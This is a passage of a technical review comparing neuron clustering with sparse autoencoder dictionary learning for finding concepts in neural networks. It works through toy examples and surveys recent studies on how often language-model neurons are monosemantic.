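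Balagansky and colleagues vary the number of active features (L0) instead of the dictionary's size. Their HierarchicalTopK method trains one SAE on the average of the errors from keeping only the strongest feature, the strongest two, and so on up to 128. Researchers can choose any L0 up to 128 after training. On Gemma-2-2B, this SAE rebuilt activations at least as well as SAEs trained separately for each L0, and its automated interpretability score was almost the same at an L0 of 128 as at 32.

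This saves training runs, but it doesn't identify the correct L0, and the maximum of 128 may be too low for this model. The loss also includes reconstructions from just one or two features, where mixing concepts reduces the error most. Training the method on artificial data with known concepts would show whether it learns the right directions or mixtures of them.

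## What each method finds when concepts share neurons

Neuron grouping and dictionary learning can give very different answers when one neuron serves several concepts. The reason is easier to see with both methods in the same form, which describes an activation x as a weighted sum of units:

x ≈ f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + … + f_m u_m.

Each unit u is a direction in activation space, and f is its strength on the current input. The units are the learned features in a dictionary and the neuron groups in a grouping. A group's direction has equal positive entries for its member neurons and zeros for all others.

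According to *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), most unsupervised methods for extracting concepts factorise the activations in this way and "only differ in their constraints". *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) shows that non-negative matrix factorisation becomes equivalent to K-means clustering if its directions must also be perpendicular. For graphs, *Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2025) shows that K-means and modularity, the score the Louvain algorithm maximises, are variants of one objective. Both methods describe a cluster by a list of ones and zeros that marks its members.

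Clustering puts each neuron in only one group, so a layer can't have more groups than neurons. Dictionary features can share neurons, and there can be more features than neurons.

### Six concepts on four neurons

Suppose a layer has four neurons and represents six concepts, each of which switches on a different pair of neurons. For example, concept {1,2} gives the activation (1, 1, 0, 0), and concept {1,3} gives (1, 0, 1, 0). Each neuron is switched on by three concepts. This made-up example is much tidier than a real layer, but it is small enough to work out exactly.

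Assume first that each input contains exactly one of the six concepts and that all six are equally common. Each neuron is active on half the inputs, and any two neurons are active together on a sixth of them. At least one of the two is active on 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/6 = 5/6 of the inputs, so their Jaccard similarity is (1/6)/(5/6) = 1/5. Their correlation is (1/6 − 1/4)/(1/4) = −1/3.

These values are the same for every pair of neurons, so the graph has no groups to find. With Jaccard similarities as link weights, the Leiden algorithm would put all four neurons together at a resolution below 0.2 and leave each one alone above 0.2. A researcher who insisted on two groups of two would have to choose arbitrarily among the three possible divisions, each of which would miss two-thirds of the variation in the activations.

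A dictionary with six features can have one direction for each pair, such as (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) for {1,2}. It then rebuilds every input exactly with one active feature, at a strength of 1.41. Using the four neurons as features would also rebuild every input exactly, but with two active features and a total strength of 2. The L1 penalty increases with total strength, so it is lower for the six pair features.

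Even with the right directions, the encoder has to distinguish overlapping concepts. When {1,2} is present at strength 1, its own feature has a reading of 1.41, and the four features that share a neuron with it have readings of 0.71. A threshold can remove the weaker readings. But if {1,3} is present at strength 2, the reading for {1,2} is also 1.41, the same as if {1,2} were present at strength 1. Keeping only the highest reading, as a TopK SAE with k = 1 does, solves the problem here. For the general case, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that there is a theoretical guarantee that a one-step encoder will work only when the directions overlap little.

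Training can produce this kind of sharing without anyone designing it. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), a small network learned a code in which each feature uses five to seven neurons and each neuron serves 10 to 12 features. The researchers moved the activations produced by one feature onto the neurons of another feature that used the same number of neurons. The network's decoder gave the second feature as its top output in every case, so the set of active neurons identifies the feature. Shi and colleagues report that this network had 50 neurons and 100 features, so two of its neurons would have about one feature in common on average. If features appeared one at a time and equally often, the typical Jaccard similarity between two neurons' activity would be only about 0.05, and a clustering method would have little co-activation to group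 neurons by.

### When one concept is more common

In real data, some concepts are much more common than others, and this can create groups. Suppose the concept {1,2} is present on half the inputs and each of the other five on a tenth.

| Pair of neurons | Share of inputs with both active | Jaccard similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
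| Each of the other four pairs | 0.1 | 0.11 | −0.52 |

A clustering method can now return two groups, {1,2} and {3,4}, which match two of the concepts but not the other four. When {1,3} is present, each group has one active neuron, and the two groups' best approximation of the activation is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The result is the same for {1,4}, {2,3} and {2,4}, so the strengths of the two groups can't distinguish these four concepts. The reconstruction misses 48% of the variation.

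The groups are also misleading about the concepts. The concept {3,4} is no more common than {1,3}, but it gets a group because neurons 3 and 4 have few other uses, while neuron 1 is usually active without neuron 3.

Pooling results from several resolutions, as Shilov and colleagues did, doesn't recover the missing concepts. With Jaccard similarities as weights, the Leiden algorithm returns all four neurons as one group at resolutions below 0.11, both pairs between 0.11 and 0.2, only {1,2} between 0.2 and 0.56, and no groups above 0.56. It never returns {1,3}, because neuron 1 is more strongly linked to neuron 2 than to neuron 3.

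The neurons contain the missing information, because an input has concept {1,3} exactly when neurons 1 and 3 are both active. Zhang and colleagues prove that combining neurons in this way can isolate a concept even if every neuron is polysemantic, provided the concept's examples and the other inputs meet certain geometric conditions. So grouping fails here because the groups can't overlap. A method that could put a neuron in several groups could in principle list all six pairs.

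The six pair directions can still rebuild every input with one active feature, but whether a trained dictionary uses them depends on b, the baseline that an SAE subtracts from every activation. So far b has been zero. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that when the L1 penalty is small, the best baseline is the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to the activations. When all six pairs are equally common, the geometric median is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the dictionary still needs one feature per concept. But when {1,2} makes up half the inputs, the geometric median is (1, 1, 0, 0), which is the activation for {1,2}.

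The best dictionary then has five features, which describe how each of the other concepts differs from {1,2}. This lowers the average L1 penalty from 1.41 to 0.77. The SAE represents {1,2}, the most common concept, by leaving every feature off, so someone labelling the features would find the five rarer concepts and miss the one that grouping finds most easily. A real layer seldom has a single activation that covers half the inputs, but it is worth checking what a dictionary has put into its baseline.

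### Two concepts at once

The dictionary has a more serious problem when several concepts are present together. If {1,2} and {3,4} both appear at strength 1, the activation is (1, 1, 1, 1). But {1,3} with {2,4} and {1,4} with {2,3} give the same activation, so even a perfect decoder could not determine which two concepts are present.

Most combinations are easier, because in 12 of the 15 possible pairs of the six concepts, the two concepts share a neuron. For example, {1,2} and {1,3} together give (2, 1, 1, 0), and no other non-negative combination of the six directions produces this. If a researcher recorded only which neurons were active, and not how strongly, {1,2} with {1,3} would look the same as {1,2} with {2,3}.

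Differences in strength can also resolve the ambiguous cases. If {1,2} is present at strength 2 and {3,4} at strength 1, the activation is (2, 2, 1, 1). No other pair of features can rebuild it, although some sets of three can, such as {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,4} at strength 1 each. A limit of two active features would therefore select the right answer, but an L1 penalty would not, because every way of building this activation from the six directions has the same total strength (4.24 when the directions have unit length).

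A classic result gives a general condition for when activations determine the dictionary. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, state it using the spark, the smallest number of directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. If at most s concepts are present at once, the activations determine the directions, apart from their order and scale, provided that

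spark > 2s.

In the example, no three directions are dependent, but some sets of four are, since {1,2} + {3,4} = {1,3} + {2,4}, so the spark is 4. This guarantees recovery when one concept is present at a time, but not when two are. If most concepts activated their two neurons unequally, the spark would usually rise to 5, which is enough to guarantee recovery of two concepts. The spark can't be higher than 5 in a layer with four neurons, so recovery of three concepts is never guaranteed.

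The theorem assumes noiseless activations and data that include every combination of up to s concepts. It also describes what unlimited data would determine, and training might still find something else. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries SAEs learn meet such conditions, and suggests that the usual encoder may be too simple to find the best solution even when they do.

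### Six concepts or four?

The example is built on six concepts, but the activations don't establish that there are six. Suppose each neuron represents one of four people, and every text mentions exactly two of them. The activations would be identical to those in the case where the six concepts are equally common. But each neuron would have a single clear meaning, and the best list of concepts would be the list of neurons.

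The dictionary's penalty would still be lower with six features, because it is 1.41 when a pair of people has its own feature and 2 when two separate features represent the pair. The advantage of using features for combinations grows with the size of the dictionary. Dorrell shows that a dictionary with enough features has the lowest penalty when every distinct direction in the data has its own feature. If texts about two of the original six concepts were also common, there would be 19 distinct directions, and a large enough dictionary would have a feature for each.

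Klindt and colleagues describe a related difficulty with coloured shapes. If a network represents a scene by adding up its concepts, then "a blue triangle and a red square" and "a blue square and a red triangle" produce the same activation. A dictionary could correctly identify blue, red, triangle and square without showing which colour goes with which shape. A feature for "blue triangle" would look more informative, but the activation would not show whether the scene contained one.

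To decide between four concepts and six, a researcher must check how the rest of the network uses the neurons. If later layers respond to neuron 1 in the same way whichever other neuron is active, four is the better answer. If some later neuron responds only when neurons 1 and 2 are active together, that pair has a distinct role in the network.

Neither method can separate two concepts that always appear together at the same strength. If {1,2} and {3,4} did this, all four neurons would have identical activations, so clustering would put them in one group and a dictionary would learn one direction, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that no method that only tries to reconstruct activations can reliably separate two such concepts without further assumptions. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, but inputs on which the two concepts occur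 separately would.

### When neurons duplicate each other

Grouping works best when neurons are redundant. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 represent only concept A, neurons 3 and 4 represent only concept B, and each concept appears in a fifth of the inputs, independently of the other. The Jaccard similarity is 1 within each pair and 0.11 between neurons from different pairs, so almost any clustering method would return the correct two groups.

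A dictionary with two features would also find the right directions, since Dorrell shows that dictionary learning is stable for sparse, independent concepts. But the researcher doesn't know that two is the right number. On the 4% of inputs with both concepts, rebuilding the activation takes a total strength of 2.83 with the two features, but could take only 2 with a third feature for "A and B". An extra feature would therefore tend to represent this combination even if the network never uses it, whereas grouping doesn't favor adding units in this way.

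The difference is larger if one concept depends on the other. Suppose A is "dog" and B is "labrador", and 80% of inputs contain no dog, 10% contain a dog of another breed, and 10% contain a labrador, which activates all four neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 still have a similarity of 1, as do neurons 3 and 4, while neurons from different pairs have a similarity of 0.5. Grouping can separate the two concepts at any threshold above 0.5.

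A dictionary with two features would instead learn one for dogs of other breeds and another for labradors that includes the "dog" neurons. This is the feature absorption that Chanin and colleagues found in real SAEs. Dorrell proves that it follows from the dictionary learning objective. In an optimal dictionary, no feature is active only when another one is. The proof covers ideal dictionary learning without a particular encoder, but a real SAE for the language model GPT-2 small was consistent with it. Dorrell checked 3,700 of the SAE's features, which form about 14 million ordered pairs, and found no violations on the kind of text used for training. There were violations on French and German Wikipedia and on code.

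The six neurons for "an" are a real example of redundancy that suits grouping. They lie in six different layers, so a dictionary trained on one layer's MLP neurons would include only one of them and couldn't show that they work together. A dictionary trained on the residual stream might find their combined effect as a single direction, but it wouldn't identify the neurons responsible.

### Sparsity, independence and redundancy

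These examples suggest that the better method depends on how many concepts are present at once, how independently they occur, and whether concepts share neurons or several neurons represent the same concept.

Sparsity matters most to dictionaries. Shi and colleagues give a simple case in which two concepts share one dimension, with one pushing the activation up and the other pushing it down. Each is present with probability p, independently of the other. If both appear, they cancel out and look like neither. A decoder with a ReLU can recover this share of each concept's variation:

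R² = 1 − p/(1 − p).

The result is 0.99 when each concept appears on 1% of inputs, 0.89 at 10% and 0.33 at 40%. A linear decoder, which has no ReLU, never gets above 0.5, however rare the concepts are. A low score from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that a concept is absent.

For larger layers, Klindt and colleagues use a rule from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. To recover N possible concepts when at most K are present, a layer needs more than roughly K × log(N/K) neurons, multiplied by an unknown constant. With a million concepts and 100 present at once, K × log(N/K) is about 920, so a few thousand neurons might be enough. But the rule assumes a good decoder and suitable directions that are known in advance. Doubling K roughly doubles the number of neurons a good decoder needs, but the known bounds for a purely linear decoder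 grow with about the square of K. An SAE's encoder is only slightly more powerful than a linear one, so as K grows, it may fail well before the activations lack the information needed to recover the concepts.

Dictionary learning also depends on concepts being independent, though they needn't be exactly so. It can separate concepts that never occur together, as the first version of the example shows. According to Dorrell, it is enough that when one concept is absent, the others still vary over their full range. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) finds that its SAE training method recovers all the features only if their co-occurrence stays below a critical threshold. Grouping is less sensitive to co-occurrence as long as the concepts use separate neurons, as with the dogs and labradors. But if two concepts nearly always occur together, grouping will merge them too.

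Grouping depends on each neuron belonging mainly to one concept. When that condition holds, redundancy helps, because every duplicate neuron makes the group easier to find. Before choosing a method, a researcher can check for redundancy by counting the neurons whose similarity to at least one other neuron is near 1. These neurons are good candidates for grouping.

It is harder to interpret a neuron that has no close partners. In the example with equally common concepts, every neuron overlaps weakly with all the others because each helps represent three concepts. But four neurons that each represented a single unrelated concept could also overlap weakly. Similarities between neurons can't distinguish these cases, so the researcher has to examine what each neuron responds to.

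## How often one neuron serves several concepts

Grouping methods assign whole neurons to groups, so a group can't be cleaner than its neurons. Suppose a tenth of a model's neurons were mixed, meaning that they had two unrelated roles, and were spread at random. A group of six neurons would have a 0.9⁶, or about 53%, chance of containing no mixed neurons, while the 42-neuron multiplication group would contain about four. If only one neuron in a hundred were mixed, the chance of containing none would be about 94% for the group of six and 66% for the group of 42. One mixed neuron seldom ruins a group, but it can link two otherwise unrelated groups.

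Most researchers used to assume that mixed neurons were very common. Cammarata recalls that in 2023, Bricken and colleagues scored neurons in their one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. He also recalls that in the same year, a project he started at OpenAI used a program to explain neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. The studies of late 2026 report far better results for neurons, but they measure different things.

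### Counting a neuron's jobs

Counting the neurons that serve several concepts requires a criterion for when a neuron serves only one. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria in current use: the neuron fires on a coherent set of inputs, it reliably detects one concept, a short description captures its behaviour, it plays a single causal role, or nobody can split it into smaller components. A neuron can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

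The test is much the same whichever criterion researchers choose. They draw neurons at random, run the model on varied text, collect inputs on which each neuron fires strongly, and sort these inputs by what they have in common. If a second concept accounts for 1% of a neuron's strong firings, a random sample of 20 will miss it 82% of the time, and a sample of 200 will miss it 13% of the time. A list of only the strongest firings is even more likely to miss the second concept if it produces slightly weaker ones.

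The sign of the activation is a further complication. In InceptionV1 a ReLU removes negative values, but many recent language models use SwiGLU neurons, which multiply two numbers:

h = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g × σ(g).

The gate g and u are both weighted sums of the block's input, and σ again turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and it never falls below about −0.28.

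| Gate g | Second factor u | Activation h |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 7.86 |
| 4 | −2 | −7.86 |
| −4 | 2 | −0.14 |
| −4 | −2 | 0.14 |

An open gate therefore allows large activations of either sign. Cammarata calls each sign a pole and counts the two poles separately. A neuron with one function on its positive pole and an unrelated one on its negative pole would count as two clean poles, even though it is still mixed for a method that groups whole neurons.

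### InceptionV1 reconsidered

Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* with Olah, now thinks that its two best-known examples of neurons that mix concepts were both mistakes. One is the cat-and-car neuron. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on Cammarata's essay, explains that he now reads this neuron as a detector of V shapes. A fox's pointed face, a jet of flame, the front of a car and the spray from a fireboat all excite it, while round faces, balls and wheels inhibit it.

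The earlier researchers saw whiskers and fur because they made their pictures by adjusting an image step by step to raise the neuron's activation as far as possible. ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that this process can add animal parts even when the neuron is unrelated to animals. Cammarata's team constrained the process to follow the activations real photographs produce, and also studied what suppresses the neuron.

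This new reading is plausible and can be tested. If it is right, generated pictures of round-faced cats should not activate the neuron, but V shapes on any kind of object should. The method Ji and colleagues used to choose between two labels would suit this case well. The reading also has to account for the cat legs that Olah and colleagues listed, which aren't obviously V-shaped.

The other example is the car signal that seemed to spread over dog neurons. After tracing gradients and ablating parts of the circuit, Cammarata's team concluded that these neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. The signal then continues to both the car and the dog classifiers. Cammarata adds that nothing in later layers uses that combination of neurons as a hidden car signal, and that he knows of no second published circuit with the right structure.

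Even if he is right about both cases, grouping neurons is no easier. The V-shape neuron still shares top images with cat neurons and car neurons, so NeuroCartography would link it to both and could merge their clusters. A neuron can detect one coherent feature and still fit poorly in any group, because that feature appears in several of the concepts that the neurons linked to it represent.

Cammarata agrees that InceptionV1's last layer is messy, but he blames the architecture, which he says made the later layers overflow. Engineers have since changed image models to help their deep layers learn, and he thinks these changes accidentally made the neurons easier to interpret. In models with such changes but the same size and training data, he finds 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easily interpretable. He gives ConvNeXt, a more recent image architecture, as an example.

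He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general, while the larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. This counts against superposition, which predicts that a network short of neurons will pack unrelated concepts together. 高 describes a harsher test in which Cammarata cut layer 3b of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. All ten were interpretable, and one, for curves and rings, replaced ten separate curve detectors.

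That layer may have been a poor choice for the test, though. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features overlapped only when they were rare. Curves are common in photographs, so those models wouldn't predict much overlap there either. Squeezing a late layer, where the concepts are rarer, would be a better test.

Older networks can have neurons that are hard to use. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* studied AlexNet, an image classifier that predates InceptionV1, and found that explanations based on neurons were less complete and less interpretable than those based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. This fits Cammarata's view that architecture matters, and it means that anyone who wants to group an image model's neurons should first check how usable they are in that model.

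### Neurons that branch

Cammarata thinks that most of the remaining mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's existing uses give rise to new ones during training. One language-model neuron first responded to "iy". As training continued, it also began responding to "diy", and later to the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only its responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

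In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He treats these numbers as rough because they depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to period steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". The labelling tool didn't detect this pattern because it processed only the preceding text.

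An imaginative person can find a chain between almost any two things, so "related" needs a control, such as asking raters to connect topics from two randomly chosen neurons. If they succeed nearly as often, the 90% figure is weak evidence. Watching a neuron during training is a stronger test, because recursive generalization predicts that the neuron will respond to "diy" before it responds to "do it yourself", while arbitrary packing predicts no such order. Cammarata says that he has followed neurons through training and that the pattern holds wherever he has looked.

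The "iy" neuron is hard to place in a list of concepts, even if its history makes sense, because it will be co-active with neurons for spelling on some texts and for home repairs on others.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report that draws on MIT Technology Review, describes sharp criticism of the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks the problems are as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's internals. That could be true even if each neuron serves a single concept, because knowing what each neuron is for is much less than knowing how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

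### Sorting firings into modes

In November, Cammarata and four colleagues at the company Goodfire published a more detailed study of one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP block consists of many small blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers first tested how many neurons matter at once. For every token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's prediction error (its loss) by only 2.9%. They conclude that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

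An average can hide damage to particular abilities, and weak activations aren't always noise. Tigges and colleagues treat reasoning separately and restore it using "double-negative" activations, presumably the kind in the last row of the table above, where the gate and the second factor are both negative and their product is a small positive number.

For each strong firing, the researchers then traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output. Together, these neurons make up the firing's subcircuit. Clustering the subcircuits gives the neuron's modes. Two firings on very different texts belong to the same mode if similar neurons cause them and similar neurons respond to them, so the modes reflect the neuron's role in the computation more than the subject of the text.

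Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode whose causal effects far outweighed those of the others. The rest had a few modes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and describe a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes.

The number of modes depends on how finely the clustering divides the subcircuits, just as the number of neuron groups depends on the resolution. Weighting modes by their effect also makes rare ones easy to dismiss. If 95% of a neuron's influence comes from one mode, it is reasonable to ignore the others when mapping the model's main concepts, but not when trying to find everything the neuron does.

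Clustering and description give a tidy answer for almost anything, so the study also applies them to random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of neurons, as a baseline. If every neuron responded to only one concept, a direction that drew equally on ten neurons would have about ten modes, so neurons should look clearly simpler than random directions. If random directions looked equally simple, that would mean the procedure had produced the tidiness. The comparison matters because even random directions often looked interpretable in InceptionV1.

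Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, then tested the descriptions in several ways. Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the alternatives were random text, which made the comparison easy. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. In a million passages, the judge would correctly pick out 950 and wrongly pick out about 50,000, so only about 2% of its choices would be right. Passages that resemble the neuron's subject without making it fire would be harder to judge than random text.

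In another test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation on each token, in the range where the neuron fires strongly. Replacing the neuron's activations with these values reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that was recoverable, the simulated values would remove about 0.006. This is better evidence than detection because it connects the description to the network's predictions.

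The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. That would be hard to do with a vague or wrong description, but an incomplete one would be enough, since an agent that knew only about the Colorado mode could still get a record activation by writing about Colorado. All three scores therefore show how well a description captures a neuron's main function, but are weaker evidence of whether the neuron has others.

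### Mixed inputs and mixed outputs

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by two researchers at Anthropic, approaches the question through the neuron's output. Each MLP neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector, w, to the residual stream. The paper describes the neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", where steering means pushing the model towards certain outputs. The context decides how much of w the neuron adds, and with which sign, but can't change w.

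The neuron that promotes "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel looks mixed when judged by its inputs, but not by its output. An automated description of when it fires, the kind many earlier studies used, doesn't mention John. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds −w. Collecting its highest positive activations would therefore turn up cases where the gate is closed and the neuron does almost nothing.

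Shone and Dunlap read such vectors with the J-lens. It uses Jacobians, tables that record how much each number later in the model changes when each number at a given layer changes slightly. Averaging these tables over many positions in many texts gives one linear map for the layer, which converts a vector into the words that vector tends to promote. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that poor gradients from some positions can make the average noisy, and they offer an improved version that mostly discards them.

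With this approach, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs between layers and found that a neuron's output vector would keep roughly the same meaning in most other layers. This suggests that output vectors from different layers are comparable, which helps with grouping neurons across layers, as with the six neurons for "an".

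The 1% isn't directly comparable to Cammarata's 90%, because he counts poles and considers mainly what makes them fire, while Shone and Dunlap count cases and consider what the neuron adds. Their phrase "at once" also excludes neurons for which w promotes one concept and −w another, since such a neuron adds only one of them at a time. If the concept of interest is "the Gospel of John" rather than the word "John", a neuron that promotes "John" for many reasons doesn't isolate it.

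Some practical evidence supports these readings. In open-weight models, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add, with no extra training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the model about as well as trained methods.

### Larger models need more neurons

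Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in a single model, so inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning every token goes through the whole MLP block, and six were mixtures of experts. For each model, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons had to be kept on each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

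In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed still rose about 20-fold.

| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
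| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

This is consistent with the claim that most neurons have one job, since a model could use 286,000 single-purpose neurons on one token. But even if only 3% of those neurons had no known job, about 8,600 unexplained neurons would be active on every token.

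The shares are also some evidence against the idea that neurons have narrow jobs. If a model needs 21.5% of its neurons on the average token, then the average neuron is needed on 21.5% of tokens. A neuron for the Titanic would be needed far less often, so many others must be needed much more often, and their jobs are probably broad. This calculation counts neurons as needed if a simple rule keeps them for having the strongest activations, and a more sophisticated rule might keep fewer.

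Neurons inside the experts of mixture-of-experts models may seem unusually selective partly because of the router. They seem this selective only when researchers measure them on the tokens that the router sends them. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with K-means instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens beforehand. This result may not carry over to the model that Tigges and colleagues used, because the study didn't run the check on that model, and its choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

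Their figure of 7.8% also leaves out the shared expert, a part of each block that handles every token, which they didn't prune. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together and allowed pruning in the shared expert too, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the same loss. That is still sparser than any of the Gemma 3 models. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure itself.

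### Which texts the tests use

These results depend on the text that researchers give the model. In ordinary text, most of what a neuron does may be familiar and easy to name. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that explanations should also predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, and should give researchers more information than the prompt does.

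The post suggests five kinds of text for further tests: prompts with new patterns that the model must learn on the spot, gibberish, rare tokens or sequences known to cause strange behaviour, documents that developers emphasise in training (such as system prompts), and malicious prompts. A neuron that has one role on encyclopedia articles might have another on any of these, though a second role on gibberish would be hard even to describe. This concern also applies to dictionaries, since Dorrell tested an SAE on new kinds of text and found violations of a pattern that had held without exception on the training text.

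A straightforward test for grouping is to form groups on ordinary text, then measure whether the members of each group are still active together on unusual text. If a neuron stops being active with its original group and becomes active with other neurons, it has a function that wasn't apparent in the ordinary text.

### Where superposition might remain

Even if each MLP neuron serves a single concept, there may be superposition elsewhere in the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, at least in models that use nearly all their capacity. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. The residual stream also needs more compression, because it carries the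 outputs of every block in fewer dimensions than a single MLP's hidden layer has. She also cites results from VPD, a method that breaks a model's weights into components, which found fewer active MLP components than there were neurons.

If she is right, grouping would work on MLP neurons, but dictionaries would still be necessary for the residual stream, where no nonlinearity distinguishes the axes from other directions.

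Cammarata is more critical of dictionaries. According to 高, he found that SAE features respond several times more broadly than the original neurons. 高 suggests that many features credited to superposition may be artefacts of the SAE, but breadth alone doesn't establish this. Small dictionaries have broad features and large ones split them, as Bricken and colleagues saw with base64, so whether features are broader than neurons can depend on the dictionary's width. A comparison between equal numbers of features and neurons, with equal numbers active at once, would be more informative.

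### Strength and sign in practice

Evidence from late 2026 supports grouping neurons in recent language models, provided the method uses strong activations and treats positive and negative activations separately.

NeuroCartography ranks inputs by a neuron's highest activation. This works in a ReLU network, but in a SwiGLU model it misses inputs on which the neuron is strongly negative. For the "John" neuron, it would return inputs on which the neuron is barely active. Ranking by absolute value instead can link neurons that are never active together. Suppose a neuron is strongly positive on the 1% of inputs that contain concept A and strongly negative on another 1% that contain concept B. Its Jaccard similarity is 0.5 with a neuron that responds only to A and 0.5 with one that responds only to B, so it links those two neurons.

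The remedy is to replace each neuron with two units, max(h, 0) and max(−h, 0), each with its own list of inputs. In the example, one unit has a similarity of 1 with the A neuron and 0 with the B neuron, and the other unit has the reverse. For Llama-3.1-8B, this doubles the graph to about 918,000 units. Neuron community discovery could use the same change, because its score is the absolute value of activation times gradient, so a neuron that does different things with different signs is currently a single node.

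A high cut-off for activation strength also reduces accidental overlap. Two unrelated neurons that are each above zero on half of all inputs will have a similarity of about 0.33 by chance. If each neuron counts as active only on the 3% of inputs that activate it most, that similarity falls to about 0.015.

But the same percentage doesn't suit every neuron. If a neuron for the Titanic fires strongly on one token in 100,000, the top 3% would contain 3,000 tokens for every one that activates it strongly, and the method would group the neuron almost entirely by its weak activations. Cammarata prefers to account for each neuron's own sparsity and range. One way is to keep the inputs on which the activation exceeds, say, half of the neuron's maximum, though a single unusually high value can then set the cut-off too high.

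A researcher can group the neurons once using strong firings and again using weaker ones, then see which neurons end up grouped with different neurons. Ablating only the weaker firings shows whether they matter. Tigges and colleagues' results suggest that most of them can be ignored for ordinary predictions, but reasoning seems to be an exception.

One way to handle the neurons that remain mixed is to make each mode its own node in the graph. The Colorado neuron could then join one group for American states and another for storms. Tracing subcircuits for every firing of every neuron would take a lot of compute, but tracing them only for neurons that link otherwise separate groups would take less.

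## Testing found concepts against chance and human judgement

Some proposed concepts come from the method or the person interpreting its results rather than from the network. Clustering produces groups and dictionary learning produces features whatever the data. People also see patterns that aren't there, as they did in the random sets in NeuroCartography's human test.

Four checks help to separate such patterns from concepts that the network has learned:

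1. Build a null model, which is a version of the analysis without the supposed source of the concepts. Score its units in the same way as the real ones.
2. Repeat the analysis with a different random seed and see which units return.
3. Test each unit's description on examples that played no part in writing it.
4. Ask a person or a language model a question about the unit that has a wrong answer, such as which of two new images activates it.

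Null scores show how likely a result is to arise by chance. Suppose a feature scores 0.85 on some test, and 40 of 199 null features score at least as high. The estimated probability of scoring at least 0.85 by chance is (40 + 1)/(199 + 1), or about 0.2, so the result is weak evidence that the feature is better than chance. If only one null feature had scored that high, the estimated probability would be 0.01.

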